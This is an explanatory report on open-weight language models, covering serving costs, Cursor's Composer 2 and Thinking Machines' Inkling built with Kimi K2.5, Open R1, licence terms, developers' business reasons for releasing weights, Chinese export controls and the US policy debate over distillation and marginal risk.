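Serving a model takes more memory than holding it, because the chips also store intermediate results for every conversation. In early 2025, Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing models, found that two servers with eight H100s each could hold DeepSeek's R1 but could answer only eight requests at once, according to its *Open-R1*. Four servers could answer 32. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for K3, according to Thunder Compute, another chip-rental company.

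A patient user could keep K3 in ordinary computer memory, which is much cheaper. K3 uses 104 billion of its weights for each token, or about 52 gigabytes, and a server can read about 576 gigabytes a second. The hosting company Featherless therefore puts the ceiling at

$$\frac{576}{52} \approx 11 \text{ tokens per second}.$$

At that speed, a 10,000-token reasoning trace takes 15 minutes. Generating the 8-billion-token reasoning data set in the earlier example would take 23 years.

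These three companies sell hosting or rent out chips, so they gain if customers think running K3 at home is hopeless. But their arithmetic is easy to check, and it is correct. Smaller companies can rent K3 by the token instead. When Moonshot released the weights, Willison counted seven hosts on the marketplace OpenRouter, most charging the same as Moonshot. Someone who rents the model this way is in much the same position as a closed model's customer, except that they can switch hosts.

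### What the file leaves out

Running a model requires knowing its architecture, so every release of weights reveals the design, but not which parts of it matter. Raschka, who writes about how language models are built, points out that each layer of Inkling contains four small components called short convolutions. Thinking Machines published no comparison with a version that lacks them, and Raschka couldn't tell how much they contribute. A developer copying the design would have to keep them without knowing whether they help, or pay to run the comparison.

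Released weights also don't show which experiments failed. While training Composer 2, Cursor found that a standard 4-bit number format made reinforcement learning diverge, meaning that errors grew until training broke down. A fast approximation for one kind of division caused the same problem after about a hundred steps. During the training of *K2-V2*, a fully open model unrelated to Kimi, learning stalled when the size of each training step fell below 1% of its peak, so the team stopped it from falling further. Nobody could work out any of this from the finished weights, and it is public because both teams wrote it down.

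The developer also lacks the training data and the computing power. Even Moonshot, which had K2's weights, data and code and the people who had made it, used a full-sized pretraining run to produce K2.5. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes further pretraining K2 on about 15 trillion tokens of text and images, roughly as many as DeepSeek used for R1's base model.

### Composer 2 and its Kimi base

The strongest evidence that a company can build on someone else's weights is Cursor's Composer 2, a model for programmers launched in March 2026. Cursor built it on Kimi K2.5 but did not say so at launch. The origin came out within days, and The Decoder added it to *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) in an update. Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, and said Cursor had access through an authorised commercial partnership with the hosting company Fireworks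 AI.

Cursor trained the model in two stages, starting with continued pretraining on a large dataset made up mostly of code. To check that this was worth the expense, it gave three copies of a smaller Qwen model different amounts of extra pretraining, followed by identical reinforcement learning. The copies that had become better at predicting code also earned higher rewards afterwards.

The second stage was large-scale reinforcement learning on programming tasks inside a copy of Cursor's product. Each attempt ran on its own virtual computer, and Cursor's system can manage hundreds of thousands of these per cluster. The table compares the resulting model with its base and two closed models. The scores come from Cursor's harness, except Claude's Terminal-Bench score, which comes from a public leaderboard.

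| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0% | 61.3% | 58.2% | 63.9% |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3% | 61.7% | 58.0% | 66.5% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1% | 73.7% | 75.8% | 76.8% |

On CursorBench, the model went from far behind the frontier to level with it. Cursor wrote that test from its own engineers' work sessions, so it closely resembles what Composer 2 trained on. It is also more realistic than most tests, since the median task involves changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in the public alternatives, and other developers can't have trained on the questions. The gain on SWE-bench Multilingual is less convincing, because Moonshot had reported 73.0% for K2.5 in its own harness. Some of the gain may come from Composer 2 learning to work in Cursor's harness.

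Cursor then released Composer 2.5, also built on K2.5 but using 25 times as many synthetic tasks. Cursor's *Composer* reports that the model scores 69.3% on Terminal-Bench, compared with 69.4% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 82.7% for GPT-5.5. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Composer 2.5 third among programming agents.

Cursor says that 85% of the compute in Composer 2.5 was its own, which leaves 15% for Kimi K2 and K2.5 together. Epoch AI's estimate for K2.5 was $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ operations. If Cursor counts compute the same way, the total is

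$$\frac{5.8 \times 10^{24}}{0.15} \approx 3.9 \times 10^{25},$$

and Cursor added more than five times what Moonshot had spent. The download saved Cursor from building a trillion-weight model, assembling trillions of tokens and finding a pretraining recipe. It saved much less of the compute bill.

Cursor also had a product that many programmers use, which few companies can buy. It now improves Composer with reinforcement learning on real sessions, with users' responses as the reward, and releases new versions several times a day.

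### Inkling

Thinking Machines also used released models, but it pretrained Inkling itself. It used 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video, about three times as many as R1's base model was trained on. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes Inkling as the first model the company trained entirely from scratch.

Weijin Research (2026) says in *Thinking Machine Lab's Inkling Model Targets Trust and Flexibility in Open-Source AI* that Inkling's design borrows from DeepSeek-V3, and that this is one reason its developer moved so fast. Inkling borrows the "mixture of experts", which splits much of the network into groups of weights and uses only a few groups for each token. It has 975 billion weights and uses 41 billion at a time. The developer changed other parts of the design, including how the model keeps track of word order.

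Inkling's post-training then began with fine-tuning on answers from open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5. According to Raschka's summary of the release, most of the post-training compute went into reinforcement learning, in which Inkling made more than 30 million attempts. R1-Zero had made about 5.3 million.

Neither kind of help depended much on having the weights. DeepSeek described its design in a paper, and Thinking Machines could have bought K2.5's answers from a hosting company. The open release gave Thinking Machines permission to train on those answers. How much they contributed is unknown, because Thinking Machines published no version of Inkling trained without them. They probably mattered most at the start, since a model learns little from reinforcement learning until some of its attempts succeed.

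Raschka compares Inkling with Z.ai's GLM-5.2:

| Test | Inkling | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| IFBench (following instructions) | 79.8% | 73.3% |
| SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) | 43.9% | 38.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 29.7% | 40.1% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 54.3% | 62.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 63.8% | 82.7% |

Raschka warns against reading much into small differences, because the figures come from different test set-ups, but 19 points on Terminal-Bench is not small. Moonshot reports that Kimi K3, released the same week, scored almost 25 points higher than Inkling on that test. A well-funded American company could see how the leading open models worked and train on their answers, but its first model was still well behind them at programming. The company was aiming mainly at customers who want to adapt a model, so programming may not have been its priority.

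Thinking Machines has what it needs to build a successor, and Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that more powerful models are already in training. But anyone who downloads Inkling is in the position Cursor was in with Kimi. In *Inkling*, Willison (2026) found almost nothing of interest in the published account of the model's training data.

### Open R1

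DeepSeek published R1's weights and a paper about its methods, but no training code and no reasoning data. Within about a week, Hugging Face started a public project, Open R1, to recreate the missing code and data. In the launch announcement, Hugging Face said that nobody outside DeepSeek knew which training settings worked best or how much data and compute models of different sizes would need.

The plan in Hugging Face's *Open R1* has three steps. The team would first reproduce the small distilled models by collecting R1's reasoning traces. It would then reproduce R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, which it expected to require large new data sets. Finally, it would put the whole process together, from base model to finished system.

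The first step went well. By May 2025 the team had published 350,000 checked traces and a 7B student trained on them. The student scored 52.7% on AIME 2024 and 89.0% on the MATH problems, compared with 51.3% and 93.5% for DeepSeek's own 7B distillation in the same tests. A 32B model that the project trained on R1's solutions to programming contest problems could beat R1 on problems from an international olympiad.

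The project never reported finishing the other two steps. Ecosyste.ms' *Open R1*, an automatic record of the project taken about a year after it began, lists no changes for seven months. The project finished the step that R1's weights directly help with, since running the model can generate any number of traces. The other two steps needed data, code and a great deal of compute.

This doesn't prove that outsiders couldn't have done it, since volunteers may have lost interest as newer open reasoning models appeared. Other groups had reproduced R1's basic method on a small scale within weeks, one of them with a 3B model for less than $30. They worked from the published description, so for that purpose DeepSeek's paper was more useful than its weights.

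### Models that come with their recipe

Fully open models supply most of what Open R1 had to reconstruct. The main pretraining set for Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), has 5.5 trillion tokens, as European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* lists it. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives the training speed of the 32B model as 1,960 tokens per second on each chip, so anyone can work out what a repeat would take:

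$$\frac{5.5 \times 10^{12}}{1{,}960 \times 3{,}600} \approx 780{,}000 \text{ chip-hours},$$

or about a month on 1,000 chips. A repeat needs no further experiments, but a successor does. Ai2 pays for its work partly through a $152 million award from the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia, which Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) describes.

*K2-V2* gives a practical reason for publishing training data. A finished model tends to lose some of its old abilities when a developer trains it further on new material. Mixing in some of the original data can prevent this, but a developer who has never seen that data has to guess at the right mixture. The paper also suggests that studies of reinforcement learning disagree partly because they start from base models whose training data outsiders have not examined.

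Cursor succeeded without Moonshot's data, perhaps because it wanted only a programming model. Its published comparison tests only programming, so it wouldn't show any loss of K2.5's other skills. Such a loss would matter more to a company that wanted a better general assistant.

Fully open models are also weaker than the best open-weight ones. *K2-V2* describes its own model as the strongest fully open one of its time, but says only that it approaches Qwen3-235B, an Alibaba model from 2025. Anyone building on existing work therefore has to choose between a stronger model with little explanation of how it was made and a weaker one with a nearly complete explanation.

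### Which models may lawfully teach

Most open-weight licences lack the ban on training competitors found in closed models' terms, but some have had one. Meta's 2023 licence for Llama 2 barred the use of the model or its outputs to improve any other large language model. Meta gave no reason in the licence, but the obvious effect was to stop rivals from training their own models on Llama's outputs for free.

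The licence for Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, dropped the ban on using Llama's outputs to train other language models. Few customers could afford to run the largest version, which has 405 billion weights, but its outputs would be useful for training smaller models. Meta advertised it for that purpose, as a model for distillation and for generating synthetic data. Under the new licence, anyone who distributes a model trained on Llama's outputs must begin its name with "Llama".

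The MIT and Apache 2.0 software licences are older and simpler. The MIT licence lets anyone use, copy, change, distribute and sell the software as long as they keep the copyright notice, and it doesn't mention outputs. DeepSeek released R1 under it and explicitly allowed others to distil from the model. The Apache 2.0 licence, which Thinking Machines chose for Inkling, grants similar rights and adds a licence to the developer's patents. A company can therefore train on Inkling's answers without breaking any agreement with Thinking Machines.

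Moonshot's terms have become stricter. Its Kimi K2 licence was the MIT licence plus one clause, quoted by Willison, that required products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2". Under the K3 licence, a company that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement before any commercial use if its group earns more than $20 million a year. Interconnected points out that nearly every large cloud company exceeds that amount. On a plain reading, the rule covers using K3 to write training data for a commercial model, so Amazon or Google would need Moonshot's consent, while most other companies would not.

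An open licence also doesn't show where a teacher model got its skills. If K2.5 learned from any of the Claude answers that Anthropic accuses Moonshot of collecting, a little of Claude's ability could have reached Inkling through K2.5's answers, even though Thinking Machines could lawfully use K2.5 as a teacher.

### Keeping up with the next version

Cursor did more with a downloaded model than any other company described here, and then stopped relying on one. After Composer 2, it wrote that it wanted to train at a much larger scale but was "bottlenecked by compute". In April 2026 it arranged to use the data centres of SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's xAI. SpaceX later bought Cursor for $60 billion, as Engadget's *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor* reports. The two then began training a much larger model from scratch with ten times the total compute, which would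 be about $4 \times 10^{26}$ operations by the estimate above for Composer 2.5. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* confirms that the new model is not built on an open-weight model.

A company without such a partner depends on what others choose to publish. Moonshot can't take K2.5 back, but it can keep its next model private or release it under terms that a customer won't accept. Switching to a newer model also takes work, even when the model is free. Cursor kept K2.5 as the base for Composer 2.5, though Moonshot had released K2.6 in April. Moving to a new base would have meant repeating much of Cursor's own training.

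A downloaded model that is four months behind the frontier on release day will be sixteen months behind a year later if nobody works on it. Cursor kept its model close to the leaders in one field for a few months by using several times the compute that had gone into the base model. Companies with smaller budgets can fine-tune for narrower tasks, but they have to wait for the next release to improve general ability.

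## What does a developer gain and lose by releasing weights?

Companies that wait for the next open release are relying on another company to keep giving away models that are expensive to build. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, told analysts in 2025, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." The analyst firm RedMonk quotes the remark in *How to Think About Open Weight Models* and describes open weights as a tactic, not a business model. A release therefore has to help its developer earn money another way.

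### Becoming the model others build on

People adopt open-weight models partly because they can adapt them without asking permission. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face, where developers also post derivatives (fine-tuned or otherwise adapted versions). The share of new derivatives based on Alibaba's Qwen models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while the share based on Meta's Llama fell from a peak of 44% in August 2024 to 11%.

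Estimates of China's overall share range from 17% to over 70%, depending on what the researchers counted.

| What the figure counts | Period | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads of new models of every kind (Longpre and colleagues) | August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% |
| Downloads of new models, as The Decoder reported them | 2025 | 44.2% |
| Downloads of leading language models (Lambert and Brand) | Total to March 2026 | 56% |
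| New derivatives of those models (Lambert and Brand) | February 2026 | 70% |
| Tokens from the most-used open models on OpenRouter (Lambert and Brand) | January 2026 | 72.7% |

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) gives the lowest figure for the American share, 15.8%. It counts at most one download per user per day and includes image and speech models. More than half of the downloads were of models from unaffiliated users and international online groups, some of which repackage companies' models. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* attributes the 44% to the same study, but the article lists 2.7 billion Chinese downloads, more than the 2.2 billion the study covered in total. The 44% probably comes from the study's live dashboard, which uses less precise public counts.

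The newest usage figures are the least reliable. RedMonk cites a report that Chinese models' share of business use on OpenRouter rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% by about August 2026. The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence* gives 30 to 46%, but doesn't make clear what that is a share of. Longpre and colleagues chose not to use OpenRouter's data because it has few users, and those users favour models that have no API elsewhere.

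Download counts are also only a rough measure of use. Automated software downloads small models over and over, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to millions of people adds one download to the count. But in all these sources, Chinese models overtook American ones during 2025.

Adoption doesn't pay the developer directly, but one benefit is that outside researchers study and improve the model for free. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) writes that when Llama was the best open model, researchers in the US and China experimented on it, and their results influenced later models. They now use Qwen, so Alibaba can probably apply much of their work with little adjustment.

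A developer also gains influence over companies that use its model as a base or a teacher, as Cursor and Thinking Machines did with Kimi K2.5. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* argues that products built on Chinese models would keep working if the releases stopped but would fall behind. Sequoia invests in American AI companies and wants them to have a legal way to train on American models' outputs, so it has reason to stress this dependence.

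Moonshot has the clearest commercial case for releasing weights. Its first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that Moonshot released the weights of later models, according to *Kimi's Tightrope*, an analysis by Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, and Kevin Xu, an investor. In October 2026 Bloomberg's *Moonshot said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027* put the company's annualised revenue at $1 billion, up from $300 million in June. Much of that growth may be due to the quality of Kimi K3, which Moonshot sold through its own service for more than a week before publishing the weights. But the earlier open releases had helped build the audience for K3.

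Few developers get this much from a release. Lambert says only the most successful open models find any users, and Llama's decline shows how quickly a leader can lose them. Chinese developers also miss out on some customers. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* reports that several organisations couldn't use Chinese models for branding or compliance reasons.

### Other companies' chips, and pressure on prices

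A developer without enough chips can release its weights and let other companies serve its customers. When Moonshot launched Kimi K2 in July 2025, the service was so slow that the company publicly acknowledged the problem a few days later, according to Mint. American export controls made it hard for Moonshot to buy Nvidia's chips, but an American host could buy them and run the same model. A year later Moonshot had to pause new sign-ups for K3. It published the weights on 27 July, and by 30 July Microsoft's customers could use the model through the hosting company Fireworks, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reported.

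Open releases also put pressure on the prices of closed rivals. A host doesn't have to recover training costs, so it can charge little more than the cost of running the model. According to Understanding AI, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya said his company 8090 had moved much of its work to Kimi K2 on the American host Groq, partly because it was far cheaper than OpenAI and Anthropic. Airbnb's chief executive gave similar reasons for relying on Qwen. RedMonk puts K3's price at about half that of Claude Opus 4.8 and a third that of Fable 5.

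It is hard to tell how far closed developers have cut their prices in response, because running a model gets cheaper every year anyway. Releasing weights also limits what the developer itself can charge, since customers can go to another host. In the 8090 example, Groq got the customer and Moonshot may have earned nothing.

### Selling something else

Companies that make their money elsewhere lose less by releasing weights. Nvidia sells the chips that most models run on, so it recovers the cost of its Nemotron models if they lead customers to buy more hardware. Lambert and Brand counted 30.7 million Nemotron downloads between August 2025 and late March 2026. IBM sells consulting and software to companies that use its Granite models, and Alibaba has a large cloud business. Thinking Machines has a training service, Tinker, which provides the kind of chips and software that anyone adapting Inkling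 needs.

These sales are hard to trace to a release. A company that downloads Nemotron might have bought Nvidia's chips for some other model, and it can run Nemotron on another maker's chips.

### Keeping a share of the hosts' revenue

For a company that sells access to its model, the main loss from releasing the weights is revenue that goes to other hosts. Suppose a closed model earns $R$. After release, total use grows by a factor $k$, the developer keeps a share $s$ of it, and the other hosts pay the developer a fraction $r$ of their sales. At unchanged prices, the developer's revenue is

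$$R\,k\,\big[s + (1-s)\,r\big].$$

If the developer keeps 40% of the use and the hosts pay it nothing, total use has to grow 2.5-fold for its revenue to recover. If the hosts pay it 30% of their revenue, growth of about 1.7-fold is enough. Profit recovers with less growth, because the developer needs no chips to earn these payments. If running the model costs half its price, use has to grow by only about a third. The 40% is hypothetical, but 30% is the most Moonshot has sought.

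The K3 licence is designed to bring in such payments by requiring large companies that sell access to the model to make a separate agreement with Moonshot AI. The rule covers companies that let customers run or fine-tune a model with real control over its inputs, settings or training data, and their revenue from any source counts towards the $20 million threshold. It doesn't cover products that only use K3 inside particular features, or services that pass requests to another host. Companies can also use K3 internally, or through one of Moonshot's certified partners, without an agreement.

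In August, Reuters' *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing* reported that Moonshot wanted up to 30% of the three companies' cloud revenue from K3. The talks were at an early stage, and the parties had not yet agreed how to audit the number of tokens sold. Moonshot had already signed similar agreements with some smaller cloud companies. Alibaba was seeking deals with major users of its new model.

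The licence has two weaknesses. The first is that courts haven't settled whether copyright covers weights, as RedMonk notes, so a host that ignored the terms might get away with it. The second is that contracts make Moonshot easier to regulate. Webster and Xu cite Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who argues that American courts might treat a simple download as an exempt transfer of information. But a revenue-sharing contract is plainly a business deal, which the US government could block by putting Moonshot on a sanctions list.

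A developer can't undo a release by changing the licence. Moonshot's new terms apply only to K3, so hosts can keep selling K2 under the old ones. Rivals can also keep studying the model and training on its outputs. Some licences restrict this, but a developer can't monitor how people use a model on their own computers, as it can when they use its API.

### Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI change course

When Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg argued that openness suited the company because selling access to models wasn't its business. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed platform. Less than two years later, Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model and called it unsuitable for open-sourcing. RedMonk reports that in August 2026 Meta promised to release the weights of Muse Glimmer, a smaller model distilled from Spark, but announced a newer version before releasing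 them. As of early September, neither was available.

Meta still earns its money from advertising, so Zuckerberg's point about revenue still applies. But by the time Meta decided to keep Spark's weights closed, it had less to gain from releasing them because Llama had a smaller following. Llama's share of the tokens from OpenRouter's most-used open models fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August, after the disappointing Llama 4.

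Alibaba has changed its policy on releasing weights from model to model. It kept Qwen3-Max closed in 2025. In 2026 it first kept Qwen 3.8-Max closed, then released a version with 27 billion weights under the permissive Apache licence and one with 2.4 trillion under a licence that restricts commercial use. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba launched its newest flagship in November without the weights. They link this to fears that hackers would misuse powerful open models, but Alibaba also earns more if customers have to use its cloud.

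Alibaba can withhold the weights of its largest Qwen model with little effect on most people who download Qwen, because Qwen's popularity comes from its small models. Six of them, with 0.6 billion to 8 billion weights each, were downloaded 32.9 million times in February 2026, about as many times as all the models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

OpenAI had kept its main models closed since GPT-3 in 2020, but in August 2025 it released the weights of two gpt-oss models. It said they came close to o4-mini, one of its smaller closed models, on reasoning tests. Both were weak at recalling facts, and the larger one answered only 16.8% of SimpleQA's questions correctly. OpenAI launched the much stronger GPT-5 the same month, so the free models competed little with its best product.

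The gpt-oss models were still popular. By Lambert and Brand's measure, gpt-oss-120b had about 20 times as many downloads six months after release as the tenth-ranked model of similar size had at the same age. As of September 2026, RedMonk's account of OpenAI's policy changes still ended with gpt-oss.

### Limits from Beijing

Chinese developers may soon need permission to release their largest models. In July 2026 Reuters' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* reported that commerce ministry officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access, including to models not yet released. The same month Xi Jinping called for more open-source AI. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi turned next to security and control, and concludes that Beijing hadn't decided how to balance these with openness.

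On 16 October the ministry published draft export controls. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a developer would need a licence to export a model's weights if the model passed any of three thresholds:

- at least $10^{26}$ operations of training compute
- at least 2 trillion weights
- a place in the world's top ten on any of several measures, which include performance and usage

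By ChinaTalk's count, no released Chinese model had reached the first threshold, but Kimi K3 and three others had passed the second. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes the rule more narrowly, as covering only models trained on "important data", meaning data that could endanger security or stability if it leaked.

The draft exempts technology that is already public, so it wouldn't cover K3, and developers have a reason to publish other large models before the rules take effect. The ministry promised simpler procedures, such as automatic licensing, for exports that involve open-source technology. If it approves open releases automatically, the rules will add little more than paperwork. Otherwise, officials could block a release.

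So far the ministry has let releases go ahead. Developers must already register such exports, and DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas use by 22 October, according to a state media account quoted in The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026). Comments on the draft closed on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the draft as a proposal on 3 December.

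### How much more do the weights give away?

When a company sells its model through an API, rivals can already learn from the model's outputs. How much more the company loses by releasing the weights depends on its position.

A leading developer loses a lot by releasing its weights. Rivals that train on Claude's answers can pick up skills such as tool use, but they still have to build a strong base model and usually finish months later. If Anthropic released Fable 5, every rival would have its full abilities that day, and other hosts could sell it for far less than Anthropic's $50 per million output tokens. Anthropic would lose the months in which it has something nobody else can sell, along with the power to ban accounts and hide reasoning traces.

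A leading developer can lose less by waiting to release a model's weights until rivals have caught up with it, but by then other open models will be as good, and fewer people will want it. With gpt-oss, OpenAI chose to release a model that was good enough to attract users but too weak to replace its paid models.

A follower gives up much less than a leader by releasing its weights. Customers who want the best model already buy from a leader, and those who want a cheap one can choose among several open models. Releasing weights brings the follower attention and lets other companies run its model on their own chips. As the follower gets closer to the frontier, it has more to sell and so more to lose. This fits Moonshot's stricter licence for K3 and Alibaba's decision to keep its newest flagship closed.

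A follower might also worry that releasing its model helps competitors overtake it. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, reportedly doubts that copying a model is enough to overtake its developer. According to the newsletter AI Under Heaven, he told ByteDance's AI division not to distil any other company's models. ByteDance had banned distilling closed models since 2023, so the new rule extends the ban to open-weight models that it could lawfully learn from. The Information reported that the aim was to avoid trouble with the White House. The Chinese outlet LatePost gave another reason, paraphrasing Zhang as saying that distillation only reproduces what Claude can already do, and that a company relying on it could keep narrowing the gap but would struggle to get ahead.

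Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, made a similar point in 2024, saying China would remain a follower unless it learned to originate as well as imitate. A company can do both. DeepSeek has invented methods that its American rivals study, and further reinforcement learning can take a student model past its teacher. Imitation holds a company back when it replaces research. A former ByteDance researcher told AI Under Heaven that some Chinese laboratories distilled from Claude "just to be fast" because they were short of chips and good data. ByteDance is much richer than most of them, so the ban hurts it less.

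If Zhang is right, a company that releases its weights loses sales sooner than it loses its technical lead. Rivals get the current model at once, but they still need their own research to build a better one.

A developer loses the least by releasing weights if it makes its money from something other than the model. Nvidia sells chips, and a rival that learns from its Nemotron models will probably do so on those chips. Thinking Machines has more to lose, because Inkling's Apache licence lets any cloud company offer to fine-tune the model in competition with Tinker, Thinking Machines' own fine-tuning service. Meta was in a strong position to give models away but stopped doing so with its best one, so even a company that doesn't need revenue from its models may not keep releasing them.

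## What follows for the debate over open release?

In July 2026 some American officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. Moonshot had just launched Kimi K3, and the White House had accused the company of building the model with Claude's answers. The argument that followed mixed the question of whether developers may publish weights with the question of whether they may train on the outputs of other companies' models, though people who agree on one often disagree on the other.

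### Who wants what

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, makes the industry's case for open release. The signatories argue that open weights let small firms and public bodies build on advanced models without paying frontier prices, and keep customers from depending on one supplier. They admit that a developer loses control of a model on release, and that later modifications are hard to trace or reverse. But they think that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that outsiders can find flaws in a model they can inspect. They ask policymakers not to confuse distillation, an ordinary technique, with misappropriation, and to handle unlawful extraction from closed models through targeted legal and commercial rules.

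In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) reports 235 signatories. Many of them profit from open models no matter who makes them. Nvidia sells the chips, Microsoft and Amazon rent out the computers, Fireworks AI sells access to K3, and DoorDash gives routine work to Kimi K2.6. Google and OpenAI, which earn most of their AI revenue from closed models, abstained at first and then signed, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Interconnects AI also signed. It is the company of Nathan Lambert, who doubts that distillation is crucial to Chinese models.

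Anthropic did not sign. On 27 July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on Anthropic's website that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has, in which case it hardly matters whether anyone publishes the weights. He also worries about cyberattacks and biological attacks. He thinks open weights add to that risk, but that a ban applied to American businesses would not reach the people who would misuse them. He asks for tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

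David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business. The chip and distillation measures would hold back Anthropic's competitors, but the testing rule would apply to Anthropic too.

Some security analysts want sanctions. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, would start with the resellers that give Chinese companies access to American models, and move on to the developers if they didn't stop. Just Security would start with DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. These analysts don't sell models, but they see Chinese AI primarily as a military threat, and sanctions would mostly hurt other people. By mid-October the government had put no company on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

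China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, said on 27 July that the American accusations had no factual basis and applied double standards, since many American companies had distilled Chinese models. A translators' note in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* points out that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that the practice is widespread in both countries. Beijing wants to avoid sanctions, and it also encourages distillation to put cheap AI into factories. Chinese developers seem less sure than the ministry of their position. According to Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), they have asked Beijing's industry regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection begins.

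### Do leaked outputs make it pointless to withhold weights?

Keeping a model's weights private inconveniences honest users, but it also limits what rivals can copy. They can still learn from the model's answers, which are a poor substitute for the weights. Toner told the Senate that distillation can speed up or replace some phases of training but can't be used to steal a model wholesale.

The difference matters more to a small group with bad intentions than to a rival laboratory. Moonshot has its own base models, chips and engineers, so it can use a few billion tokens of Claude's text to make a better model within months. A small group can't pretrain a large model.

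A group without the computing power to train a model from scratch can still download one and fine-tune it, which may take very little computation. The s1 team fine-tuned a 32B model on a thousand Gemini reasoning traces in about seven chip-hours. For a narrow skill, then, a shortage of computing power is a weak barrier. The owner's control over what the teacher model will write is a stronger one. Claude, for example, refuses many requests for help with attacks, so a group can't train on those answers, and Anthropic can monitor the account and close it.

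Released weights remove that barrier. As Solaiman and colleagues note, nobody can monitor a model that runs on its user's own hardware. The size of the largest models gives some protection, since K3's weights alone fill the memory of 20 H100 chips, but a group can rent those by the hour. Withholding weights therefore delays a rival laboratory by some months, and may keep a capability from a small group until somebody publishes a comparable model.

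### Does release hand rivals the frontier?

Contrary to the opposite argument, most releases of model weights do not give away the lead, because the models are behind the frontier when they come out, by about four months on Epoch AI's general index and eight to ten months on private benchmarks. Nobody caught up with GPT-5 by downloading gpt-oss, for example, and a company already at the frontier learns little from such releases.

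Releases help followers catch up with one another. CNAS warns that once one Chinese developer has distilled an American model's skills into its own model, others can distil them from that model without restriction. American followers can also learn from other followers' models, as Thinking Machines did when it trained Inkling partly on Kimi K2.5's answers. A follower's release can therefore spread a leader's skills to companies that never opened an account with the leader.

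No leading developer publishes its best model. If one did, the argument would be right, but a law against the current kind of release would protect little of the American lead.

### What a release adds

Researchers often judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do with closed models, older open models and web searches. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) set out this test and found too little research to measure the marginal risk of threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. That July the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, used the same test and advised the government to monitor open models but not to restrict them yet.

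For example, in the simulated network attack used to test hacking ability, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11. Anyone could already download GLM-5.2, so by this measure the release of K3 added six steps rather than 17.

The test can miss cumulative change when regulators apply it to one release at a time. Two more releases that each added six steps would take attackers to step 29, beyond the best closed models of July, yet each would look like a modest change. Regulators also have to consider how far the whole series of releases has advanced attackers.

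Distillation changes what would have happened without the release. Let $h$ be the expected harm from each month in which anyone can download a capability, and $m$ the number of months before somebody else would have published an equally capable model anyway. The release then adds roughly

$$h \times m.$$

Distillation can lower the marginal risk of each release while raising the total risk. If it helps other developers catch up in five months instead of eight, the harm that a developer's release adds falls by three-eighths. But the public is no safer, because the capability becomes available three months earlier even if that developer publishes nothing.

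One complication is that the released model is itself a teacher, and a better one than any API. Publishing it shortens $m$ for the next model, so some of the later harm should also be attributed to this release.

Distillation also spreads some capabilities much faster than others. Closed models refuse most requests for working attacks, which may be one reason K3 was still well behind the best American models at hacking. For hacking and biology, $m$ may still be long, and a release that was ahead in either field would add a great deal even if its general scores were unremarkable.

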